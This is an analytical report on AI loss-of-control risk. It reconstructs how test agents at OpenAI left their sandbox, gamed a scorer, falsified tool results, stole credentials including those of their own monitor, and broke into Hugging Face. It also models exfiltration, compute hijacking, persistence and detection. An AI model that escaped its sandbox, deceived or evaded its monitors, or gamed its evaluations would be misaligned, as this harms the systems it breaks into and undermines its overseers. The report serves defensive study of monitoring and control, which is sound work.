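In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems of the time lacked the full combination of capabilities needed for loss of control. Nearly all the strongest results above came later, as did the real intrusions by AI agents. Anthropic traced four of those intrusions to tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet.

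The judgement may still be correct, because it concerns the combination. In every test, researchers supplied the missing parts, whether the weights, suitable machines or the instruction to begin. But the judgement is no longer good evidence that AI systems can't break into a secured network or make working copies of a model. The table gives the best evidence for each stage and what is still missing.

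| Stage | Best evidence | Was anyone defending? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to begin | Misuse in 0.6–1.6% of Siren scenarios for recent Claude models; unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs | No active defence in Siren; only general security monitoring at AISI | The agents were pursuing assigned tasks, and many suspected a test |
| Evading monitoring | GPT-6 Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when told to | Yes, automated monitors | How often a model would try unprompted, with people ready to respond |
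| Taking over a network | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy | Protection software but no security team | The success rate against people who investigate and respond |
| Exfiltration | Agents copied Qwen's weights to a hacked machine, with up to 81% of runs ending in a working copy | Nobody | The weights were within easy reach, unlike those of a guarded frontier model |
| Compute | In the same experiments, agents took over machines with suitable chips | Nobody | The researchers supplied the machines, and a frontier model needs many more chips |
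| Money | Agents opened cryptocurrency wallets but failed identity checks | Yes, the checks themselves | The tests predate current models |
| Replication and persistence | Qwen3.6-27B spread through three machines in under three hours | Nobody | It was one demonstration, and nobody tried to remove the copies |
| Influence | AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and professional canvassers | Not in the persuasion study; a human reviewer stopped the July attempt | The step from persuading individuals to controlling institutions |

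## When AI agents have gone out of bounds, who noticed and how soon?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed within about two and a half days. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were responsible, although in May one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The case is the most detailed evidence so far on the detection probability d, which capability tests hardly measure.

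### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. They ran in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for ways to cheat.

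METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 agent transcripts. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all used the same OpenAI server to install software, and some found a way to leave messages on it. Three hours after the first message on the main channel, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

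The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they believed that an automated judge would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they looked for a way to fool it, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find clues. OpenAI was not running such a judge, and METR thinks the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

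On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. Early the next morning, a Saturday, the agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several clusters, or groups of linked servers. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appear to be related to the tests, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

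Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. All 11 agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some unrelated process shut them down. So the attack had already weakened considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them posted that their credentials no longer worked, and one decided to wait, judging that the service was probably overloaded.

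### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion "largely with AI of our own", according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which doesn't give the hour of the first alarm. The first secrets leaked at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and the last recovered action dates from 14:14 on 13 July, so detection came at most about 58 hours after the first leak, and most of those hours fell on a weekend. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to the extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

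Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know who was behind it (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but not which model they were running on (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had touched its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's research systems, but nobody connected this with Hugging Face until 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them during its clean-up. Its investigation had also found the name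 of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

The victim noticed first, and the company that ran the agents had to reconstruct what happened from the victim's evidence. The staged models would predict the opposite early in a campaign, when the developer should be best able to see what the agents are doing.

### Eight weeks of earlier signs

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents but missed the warning signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

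The agents had been leaving one another notes since 12 May, and by 26 May some had used the same software server to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access, but both continued. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged related activity. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message channel, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

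The server finally drew attention late on 4 July, when the agents used it so heavily that it crashed. Investigators looking into the crash on 5 July found the takeover, took the server offline and closed the route the agents had used. The managers responsible for incidents still didn't realise what the message channel meant. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents tried and failed three times to reach outside addresses on the first day. They succeeded through a different flaw at 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the repair.

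| Stage reached | Date of the act | Who first noticed | Detection lag | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the internet from the test environment | 26 May | An OpenAI team | Very short | The activity continued |
| Control of OpenAI's software server | 26 June | OpenAI's responders, after a crash | 9 days | A rebuilt server; tests resumed two days later |
| Reaching the internet again | 8 July | OpenAI, after an alert on 19 July about other activity | At least 11 days | Shutdown of the tests |
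| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | At most two and a half days | Lockout on 13 July |
| The same break-in, traced to its source | 11 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | 9 days | Public statement on 21 July |
| Control of part of OpenAI's research cloud | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | The alert came before the most serious steps | Responders began to stop the tests five and a half hours later |

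The last row covers a separate series of actions by agents running another unreleased model. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began to stop the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They took control of the machine their server ran on and created a new administrator account. Even immediate detection would not have prevented any of this, because the delay was in responding to the alert.

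Detection lag is hard to measure because it depends on what counts as noticing. On 27 June, an alert showed the relevant activity to people who could have stopped the test, but they judged it acceptable. That was two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't understand what they had done there until nine days after the break-in.

The probability d in the earlier formulas is the chance that an attempt is noticed *and* stopped. OpenAI's people or tools noticed the agents on at least four occasions (26 May, 27 June, 5 July and 19 July), but nothing was stopped on the first two. The third interrupted the agents for two days, and only the fourth ended the tests. OpenAI reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July, but found one more version still running on 29 July. Four occasions in one company are far too few to give a rate, but an analyst who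 based d on how often an alarm goes off would have set it far too high for this case.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote down their intentions quite openly, but OpenAI designed the system after it knew what to look for. The claim also doesn't cover how staff would have responded to the alert. The new rules address this by requiring staff to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

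### How far along the chain did the agents get?

The agents got far through the middle stages of a takeover but did little in the final ones. They left their sandbox, took over parts of two companies' networks and copied out private data, including a 731-megabyte test dataset that they brought back into OpenAI's environment. They also used computers belonging to others, including a workspace that a customer rented from the cloud company Modal.

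OpenAI's report doesn't mention money, any copying of model weights outside OpenAI, or any agent setting up a working copy of its model there. The commands that ran at Hugging Face came from models still running on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could end the campaign by switching those models off. If the weights had also left, copies could have spread during the nine-day delay.

Persistence is a mixed case. The agents created lasting accounts and left behind keys and code. On 19 July, agents running a different model found some of this material and used it to regain administrator control, so no single agent had to keep running for the access to last.

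The agents made almost no attempt to gain influence over people. One agent suggested to the others that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get past security. The agents had far more influence over each other. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and more than 90% of the agents that were active on the channel before the attack joined it.

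### Would a rogue AI be harder to notice?

The agents in this case were trying to get a passing grade. METR had the reasoning of 100 of them classified, and 97 showed an interest in the automated scorer. This was the main reason about 60 of them joined the attack, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nothing in either investigation suggests a plan to gain power.

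The agents did hide things, though mostly from automated systems. METR found that agents often reasoned about how to get round automated security checks at both companies, and that in about 7% of the transcripts an agent falsified tool results. All the falsified results it found were small, obvious tests of the technique. Reasoning about how to escape *human* attention was rare and weak. The clearest examples were bland descriptions on malicious files, such as a change to Hugging Face's code that an agent labelled as diagnostics.

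An AI system that was hiding from people would presumably have been quieter and would not have crashed the server, since a copy trying to stay on a server has every reason to keep it working. Breakage has helped to expose other agents too. *Signals in the Noise* describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

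Other features of the case made detection harder than usual, so the bias runs in both directions. The tests ran without the protections that OpenAI puts around its public products. One of these is a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. In OpenAI's preliminary trials, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the recorded runs it examined. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring of model reasoning more on internal coding work than on research tests.

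This gap explains how 700 attackers could escape notice. If OpenAI had had a 1% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, it would have had a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. But the chances weren't independent, because one blind spot hid them all, much like the broken monitor in the earlier example. Detection may also depend on whether a monitor looks at agents together or separately. *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (Kitaoka, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that viewing a whole team's history raised more suspicion than viewing single agents.

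The agents themselves witnessed the attack, but none of them told a human. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and a few declined to take part or limited what they did. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only between three and six agents that considered raising the alarm. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. These findings give developers little reason to count on models to report one another, at least when the models have no obvious place to report to.

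METR's findings also have limits. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI, and the record was so long that they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. They studied only the period up to 13 July, so their findings don't cover the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text.

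### The cases nobody has found

A case involving a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, came to light more slowly than the Hugging Face case. The act took place on 18 June and was discovered in August, at least six weeks later. The government, which was the affected party, heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the act.

There are many more incidents than the well-documented ones. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, in addition to the intrusions it traced to misconfigured tests, and METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst. Without such logs, nobody can say what share of unauthorised acts is discovered, which is needed to estimate d.

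The known lags also understate how long discovery takes, because the slower discoveries haven't happened yet. In the earlier example of a hidden copy with a 2% chance of discovery each day, the average lag is 50 days. But an analyst who checks 30 days after a set of such incidents will know about only 45% of them, and the average lag among those is about 14 days. Since nearly all the serious incidents date from 2026, any average taken now is too low for the same reason, and it also leaves out incidents that nobody ever discovers.

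An undiscovered case need not be dramatic. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have found it through the alert of 19 July, but that alert came from a different set of agents doing something else. If Hugging Face had missed it and there had been no alert, the 700 agents would have finished their runs and stopped, and the break-in might have remained unknown.

### Could public data reveal an escaped AI?

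*Signals in the Noise* appeared in June 2026, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and warned that nobody had tested its methods against a real loss of control because there was no confirmed case. The attack provides only a partial test, since the models never left OpenAI's machines.

Some of the evidence was public during the attack. The agents exchanged commands and results through ordinary public web services, and they put stolen material, some of it encrypted, in public repositories on Hugging Face. Activity in public repositories is one of the 12 traces in the study, which rates it as easy to monitor and of medium value. Yet OpenAI's report credits no outsider with spotting any of it. A few odd files on a site that hosts so many datasets mean little to someone who isn't already looking for them.

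Traffic from an agent to the company that runs its model, which the study rates as the most reliable trace, would not have helped here because the agents were inside that company. Conversations that users share online, which the study rates highly on both feasibility and value, would not have helped either, since a model under test has no users. Attribution was even harder. Hugging Face could not name the model even with its own server logs, so someone with only public data could not have done so either.

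Public information did help in one way. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in promptly, so when OpenAI came across Hugging Face's credentials, it already knew of an unexplained intrusion by AI agents and took only a day after its own alert to connect the two. Disclosures by victims may be the most useful public data for a developer that has lost track of its agents.

An AI running on its own outside its developer's systems would be harder to detect than the study's list of 12 traces suggests. The most directly relevant trace, unexpected connections or replication across computer networks, is the only one the study rates low on feasibility, though the rating would be high if regulators had access to companies' records. The study concludes that public data alone is not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

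The methods are better suited to detecting an AI agent that an institution has legitimately installed and that gradually exceeds what its operators meant it to do, because such an agent leaves traces in complaints, budgets and shared conversations. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has already collected hundreds of incidents from conversations users posted. The study recommends putting near-term effort into this problem because existing AI systems are already capable of this kind of failure.

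## At which stage does added defence reduce the risk most?

If a rogue AI gets one attempt per stage, halving its chance of passing any stage halves its chance of completing them all, whether that stage comes first or last. Cutting the chance of passing one stage from 10% to 5% helps as much as cutting another from 90% to 45%, so the defender should work on whichever stage's chance is easiest to halve. If the AI can retry, improving detection usually reduces the risk more than hardening the stages does, provided somebody responds before the AI has finished.

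### Hardening or detection?

In the five-stage example, each attempt has a 60% chance of working (p) and a 20% chance of being detected (d). The table shows the AI's chance of completing all five stages when the defender improves only one of them.

| Change at one stage | One attempt per stage | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Halve p to 30% | 1.3% | 13.5% |
| Double d to 40% | 1.9% | 11.8% |

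If the AI gets one attempt per stage, hardening reduces the risk more than detection does. Halving p halves the AI's chance of passing, while doubling d only lowers its chance of escaping notice from 80% to 60%. With unlimited attempts, detection is better, because hardening makes the AI fail more often but only detection stops it from trying again. Hardening is still slightly better with three attempts per stage, but detection is better from four onward.

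The pattern holds for other numbers too. With unlimited attempts, the odds of passing a stage are p(1 − d)/d. Halving p halves those odds. Doubling d more than halves them, because it doubles the denominator and also reduces the numerator. With a single attempt, halving p lowers the chance of passing more than doubling d does, unless d is above one third.

Detection also works best at stages that are already hard. Suppose the defender adds a 10% chance of detection per attempt to a stage that had none. If p is 60%, the AI's chance of eventually passing falls from 100% to 84%. If p is 5%, it falls to 31%, because the AI would need about 20 attempts on average and risks exposure on each one. A defender who can add detection at only one stage should therefore look for the one where the AI is likely to fail most often.

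Some experts think the industry already relies too much on detection. Seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They questioned the dominant approaches to safety, which are studying models' internal workings and reading their written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The index advises Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection.

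The objection is strongest for a stage that the AI would pass on its first try. If the AI can retry, prevention without detection mostly delays it. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if they approached their own danger thresholds. This is a stronger argument against detection, because an alarm is less useful at a company that has not committed to acting on it.

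### An alarm has to come in time

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have a method for working out where an alarm is useful. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007) describe it in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The analyst considers an adversary path, which is the series of actions an intruder must complete, such as getting through a fence, an outer door, a wall and an inner door, and then destroying a pump. Each step is given a chance of detection and a delay, the time the intruder needs to complete it.

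The analyst starts at the pump and works backwards, adding up the delays until they exceed the time the guards need to arrive. This place is the critical detection point. The guards can interrupt the intruder only if the alarm is raised before it. The analyst therefore measures a site's security by the chance of detection up to that point, not over the whole path. The method assumes that the intruder will sneak until that point and rush from then on.

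The same calculation works for an AI taking over a network. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours, so with that response time an alarm would have to come in the first 9.9 hours. With the invented 5% hourly chance of detection from the earlier example, the defenders would notice in time in 40% of such runs. If they could respond within 30 minutes, that share would rise to 53%.

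The difference grows as attacks get faster. For a six-hour attack, the slow response would be in time in only 2.5% of cases and the fast one in 25%. Doubling the hourly chance of detection would raise the slow response's figure only to about 5%.

Whitehead and colleagues also conclude that delay before detection adds nothing, because no guards are on their way while the intruder works on the first door. A cap on outgoing data therefore helps most if an alarm goes off as soon as the copying starts. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file of weights would take 23 days to copy, and with an immediate alarm the developer would have nearly all of that time to respond. Delay does help before the first alarm if the risk of discovery builds up over time, as it does for the hidden copy in the earlier example.

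In the Sandia method, an alarm counts as a detection only once a person has judged it to be real. By that standard, OpenAI's alert of 27 June was not a detection, because staff looked into the activity and let the test continue.

Frequent false alarms make such misjudgements more likely. One remedy in the manual is to react only when two unrelated sensors go off close together. If each sensor gives six false alarms an hour, requiring both to go off within the same minute reduces the total to 0.6 an hour. But if each sensor catches 70% of real intruders, both together would catch only 49%, so this remedy also lowers d.

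A rogue AI in its developer's data centre is already an insider, and sensors on entrances do little against someone with authorised access. Durán and Wyss study human insiders at nuclear sites in *Extended Probabilistic Path Analysis to Evaluate Operational Strategies to Mitigate Insider Adversaries*. They count a site's routine tracking of its nuclear material as a form of detection, alongside its sensors. An AI developer could also regularly check where copies of its weights are and what its chips are running.

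### Going round a strong defence

Most sites have many paths an adversary could take. In *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, material for a Sandia training course, Rodriguez (2007) draws a site as a series of areas separated by protective layers. The example site has five layers with two or three ways through each, which makes 72 paths to the vault. The most vulnerable path determines how secure the site is.

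It therefore matters which route is most weakly defended, though not which stage is. Suppose again that a rogue AI has a 40% chance of buying the compute it needs and a 30% chance of hijacking it. If it has time to try only one, it will try to buy. A defender who makes buying impossible lowers the AI's chance of getting the compute only from 40% to 30%, because the AI switches to hijacking. A weaker measure that cut the chance of buying to 30% would achieve as much. If the AI can try both, halving its chance of buying lowers its overall chance from 58% to 44%, much less than the halving a defender might expect.

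Whitehead and colleagues recommend balanced protection, in which an intruder meets equally effective obstacles on every route. A costly vault door is wasted if an intruder can get through the wall around it in seconds with hand tools. They add that perfect balance is neither possible nor desirable, since a wall may be thick for structural reasons and nobody should weaken it to match the door.

Some routes skip a layer, which the training material calls a jump. For example, if the vault room shares a wall with the outer building, an intruder can break through that wall and bypass the room in between. Similarly, a rogue AI whose weights are already public can skip the exfiltration stage.

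### Does the defender need to stop only one stage?

Hutchins and colleagues argued that stopping one stage of an attack stops the whole attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, makes what sounds like the opposite point about attacks on power grids and water systems. Defenders of these systems have to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs to find only one that they overlooked.

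An attacker has to pass every stage but needs only one route through each, so defenders can stop the attacker at any single stage, but only by closing every route through it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 methods that attackers could use to steal weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in. If each method had a 2% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who tried all 38 would have a 54% chance that at least one worked.

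That calculation exaggerates the danger, because many of the methods are only part of a longer attack and a rogue AI could hardly carry out an armed break-in. But RAND says that different kinds of attack can often be independent paths to the weights, and that extra spending against one kind does not make up for gaps in the defence against another.

The defence also has to hold every time. In the example with one attempt per stage, the defender stops 97.5% of campaigns, but an AI that can keep starting new ones will more likely than not complete the chain by its 27th campaign. A defender can therefore rely on a single stage only if the AI cannot skip that stage and the defence covers every route through it in every campaign.

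### How well do developers protect their weights?

Exfiltration looks like a good candidate for such a stage, at least for models whose weights are secret. RAND defines five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the table lists only some of what each one adds.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers required |
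|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs; multifactor login | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers; logs of all sensitive actions | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights harder to copy; automatic alerts for unusual behaviour; decoys | 2 |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; a waiting period for review | 4 |
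| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for stored weights | 8 |

SL3 is the lowest level that accounts for insiders, so a developer would need at least that level against a rogue AI. It may not be enough, because RAND had in mind human insiders such as disgruntled employees. A model that can take over a well-secured network by itself may be closer in skill to the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

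*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online commentary written after April 2026, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, though this is an outsider's estimate. It also reports that in April, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor, on the day its limited release began. This fell far short of copying the weights, but it bypassed the main defences.

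In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a plan to reach it, with a target of 2028 or 2029. Model weights would be kept in enclaves that run only approved code, inside a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent theft even if the other measures failed. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of these defences to work against a misaligned model too, but the draft has no measures designed specifically for one.

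Experts disagree about how useful it is to limit outgoing data. Some of those RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

The layers in the last column of the table help only if they are independent. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time, including a 1% chance of a flaw that makes every layer fail at once. Two layers then fail together 1.8% of the time, and four layers 1.0%. Eight layers also fail together 1.0% of the time, so the last four add almost nothing. Once a defender has four layers, halving the chance of the shared flaw halves the risk.

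To avoid one such flaw, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. The layered controls that cut simulated incidents by 88% in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* had no comparable shared flaw, but real controls may. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that was monitoring them, so the failure to protect those credentials could also have caused detection to fail.

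Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a rogue AI could still escape by taking algorithmic insights, the techniques that make a model good. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's levels to these insights. They identify 44 methods of attack and note that some insights fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. A cap designed to stop terabytes of weights would not catch them. A rogue AI that took only the insights would still have to train a new model, which requires far more compute than running a stolen one.

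### What can cloud providers and banks add?

A cloud provider that checks its customers' identities makes it harder for a rogue AI to buy compute, but this does less against hijacking. During the July attack, the agents used a workspace that a customer had rented from Modal, so a check on new customers would not have stopped them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes controls on the chips themselves. Sellers would need a licence that records each high-end chip and its recipient. A chip could estimate its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and stop working if it crossed a border without permission. It could also require regular authorisation to keep running. The paper suggests adapting security features that NVIDIA's H100 chips already have. These controls were proposals in 2025, and according to the paper they would reduce smuggling but not end it.

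The proposals are aimed at chip smugglers, and a hijacked chip in its registered data centre would pass a location check. Regular authorisation looks more useful against a rogue AI, because it lets somebody switch the chip off remotely. But that person would first have to know which chips the AI was using.

Defences against an AI acquiring money include hardening, such as the identity checks that stopped agents in older tests, and detection, such as monitoring payments for suspicious patterns. Neither is likely to block every way of getting money. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that North Korea has taken billions through computer intrusions and cryptocurrency theft despite sanctions. A rogue AI might also need little money, so hardening financial controls is a weak defence on its own.

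They may be more valuable for detection, if banks and cloud providers know what to look for. Suppose ten outside organisations each have an independent 2% chance of noticing an escaped AI. The chance that at least one notices is 18%, close to that of a single developer with a 20% chance. If a warning from the developer describing the signs of the escape raised each organisation's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one notices would rise to 65%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has tested how much a warning would help. But sharing information costs much less than building another layer of security, and it seems to have worked in July, when Hugging Face's quick disclosure helped OpenAI identify its own agents.

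### Early defence and late defence

The case for early defence is that the developer can end the whole campaign by switching the model off before it escapes, whereas finding a copy afterwards removes only that copy. If 20 copies each had an independent 10% chance of passing a later stage, at least one would get through 88% of the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that humanity might never regain control after letting a single powerful AI loose, and treats the public release of dangerous weights as irreversible.

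That warning assumes an AI that could already defeat any outside attempt to stop it. Chips seriously constrain a weaker AI. Each copy of a frontier model needs at least eight chips, so 20 copies would need at least 160, and every chip has an owner who might notice the copy running on it.

The case for late defence begins with doubt that early defence can ever be good enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it implausible that AI companies could keep their weights safe from a superpower. Trying could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers the companies depend on. The paper recommends enough security to stop terrorists and insiders, and close tracking of chips, which few companies can make and which are mostly in large data centres. Its argument is about states stealing weights, but it also applies to a rogue AI that becomes as good at hacking as a state.

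Late defences also cover models from every developer. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, three of the nine companies it assessed. If each of the nine had an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be 8.6%. If a single company cut its own risk by 90%, the total would fall only to 7.8%. A control on compute that halved each escaped model's chance of getting any further would cut the risk from all nine roughly in half. Such a control would also be less likely to have the same weaknesses as a developer's own defences, because different people would run it on different systems.

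The best place for the next measure therefore depends on who is adding it. A developer with secret weights should probably start with the steps just before the weights leave its systems. An AI is likely to fail often when it tries to get into a well-guarded store of weights, which makes each alarm more valuable, and slow copying leaves time to respond. Once a shared flaw accounts for most of the remaining risk, adding more layers there helps little. A government has to consider the least careful developer as well as the most careful, so it has more reason to track compute and get companies to share warnings. For a model whose weights are already public, most of the protection has to come from defences against copies running elsewhere.

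## What does a rogue AI keep when an attempt fails or is caught?

A failed attempt sets a rogue AI back much less if it keeps what it has gained. Suppose the AI passes each of five stages 48% of the time, as in the earlier example, and can always try again. If every failure sends it back to the first stage, it needs about 74 attempts at individual stages, on average, to complete the chain. If it keeps every stage it has completed, it needs about 10. Real cases probably fall in between, depending on the carry-over, which is what the AI still has after a failed or detected attempt.

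### Starting again or carrying on

The lower figure is for an AI with a 48% chance of passing each stage. It needs an average of 1/0.48 attempts per stage, or about 2.1, so passing all five stages takes an average of 10.4 attempts.

For the higher figure, write Eₖ for the average number of attempts it takes to complete the first k stages when every failure means starting again. The AI first has to complete k − 1 stages, which takes Eₖ₋₁ attempts, and then makes one attempt at stage k. If that attempt fails, which has a probability of 1 − s, the AI faces the whole task again. So

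Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − s)Eₖ

and solving for Eₖ gives

Eₖ = (Eₖ₋₁ + 1)/s

Since E₀ is zero, the average number of attempts for one to five stages is 2.1, 6.4, 15.5, 34.3 and 73.5. Each extra stage more than doubles the total, whereas an AI that keeps its progress needs about two more attempts per stage. Starting again also exposes the AI more often. With a 20% chance of detection per attempt, defenders would notice it about 15 times in the 74 attempts needed for five stages, compared with about twice in 10 attempts if it kept its progress.

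The table adds two cases between the extremes.

| What the AI loses | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| All its progress, after any failure | 74 |
| All its progress, but only when somebody detects an attempt | 24 |
| All its progress except the first two stages, once it has completed them | 22 |
| None of its progress | 10 |

The second row uses the earlier split, in which 32% of attempts fail silently and leave the AI at its current stage, while 20% are detected and send it back to the start. In the third row, the AI needs 6.4 attempts to get through the first two stages and 15.5 to get through the other three.

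A single permanent gain therefore avoids most of the extra attempts caused by starting again, and it avoids the most when it comes near the middle of the chain. If the AI could keep only the first stage, or could keep its progress only after the fourth, it would need about 36 attempts instead of 22. Exfiltration comes near the middle of most published lists of stages, and it is also the stage defenders are least able to reverse.

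### What might survive

Once a rogue AI's weights have been copied, the developer can delete the copies it finds but can't be sure there are no others. In the replication tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each working copy had the full weights and no longer depended on the machine it came from. In a few successful runs, the agent downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. If a model's weights are public, a person or an AI could set up a new copy even after every copy on the hacked machines had been deleted.

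Stolen weights lose some of their value over time. A copy taken in June will be no more capable in December unless it can pay for further training, and the defenders will probably have better models by then.

Credentials are easier to take back, since a company can cancel a password or key within minutes, but it is difficult to know which ones an intruder has. After the agents at OpenAI read 956 stored secrets on 19 July, the safe assumption was that all 956 needed replacing. Accounts that an intruder creates for itself are even harder to identify, because they don't appear on any list of what the company has lost.

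Whether defenders can take back a rogue AI's money depends on where the AI keeps it. A bank can freeze an account, but no bank controls a cryptocurrency wallet if only the AI has the keys. Even then, an exchange can refuse to convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can block them. If the AI quickly spends its money on computing time, there is less left to freeze.

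An agent normally forgets what it learned when its run ends, because a model's weights don't change while it works. The knowledge survives only if the agent has left it somewhere that a later agent can read it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did with their message channel. Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* reports that in a November 2026 test by the security company Irregular, a record of terminated runs helped later runs get past the same control.

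The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* summarises a popular account of the OpenAI case by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which three groups of agents followed one another over three months. In this account, OpenAI's interventions or the end of a run wiped out one group, and the next rebuilt itself from the traces. This description is second-hand and rather dramatic, but it fits the events of 19 July, when later agents used access that earlier ones had left behind.

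Knowledge could also reach successor models through training. Developers train models partly on text from the internet, which now includes detailed reports of what these agents did and how investigators traced them. It isn't known whether training on such reports makes a model better at avoiding detection.

### The attempts on Epoch AI's website

In a case from October 2026, AI agents kept trying after being blocked and shared knowledge with each other. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, was testing whether agents would act without authorisation when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards on, but Epoch AI has not independently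 checked which models were involved.

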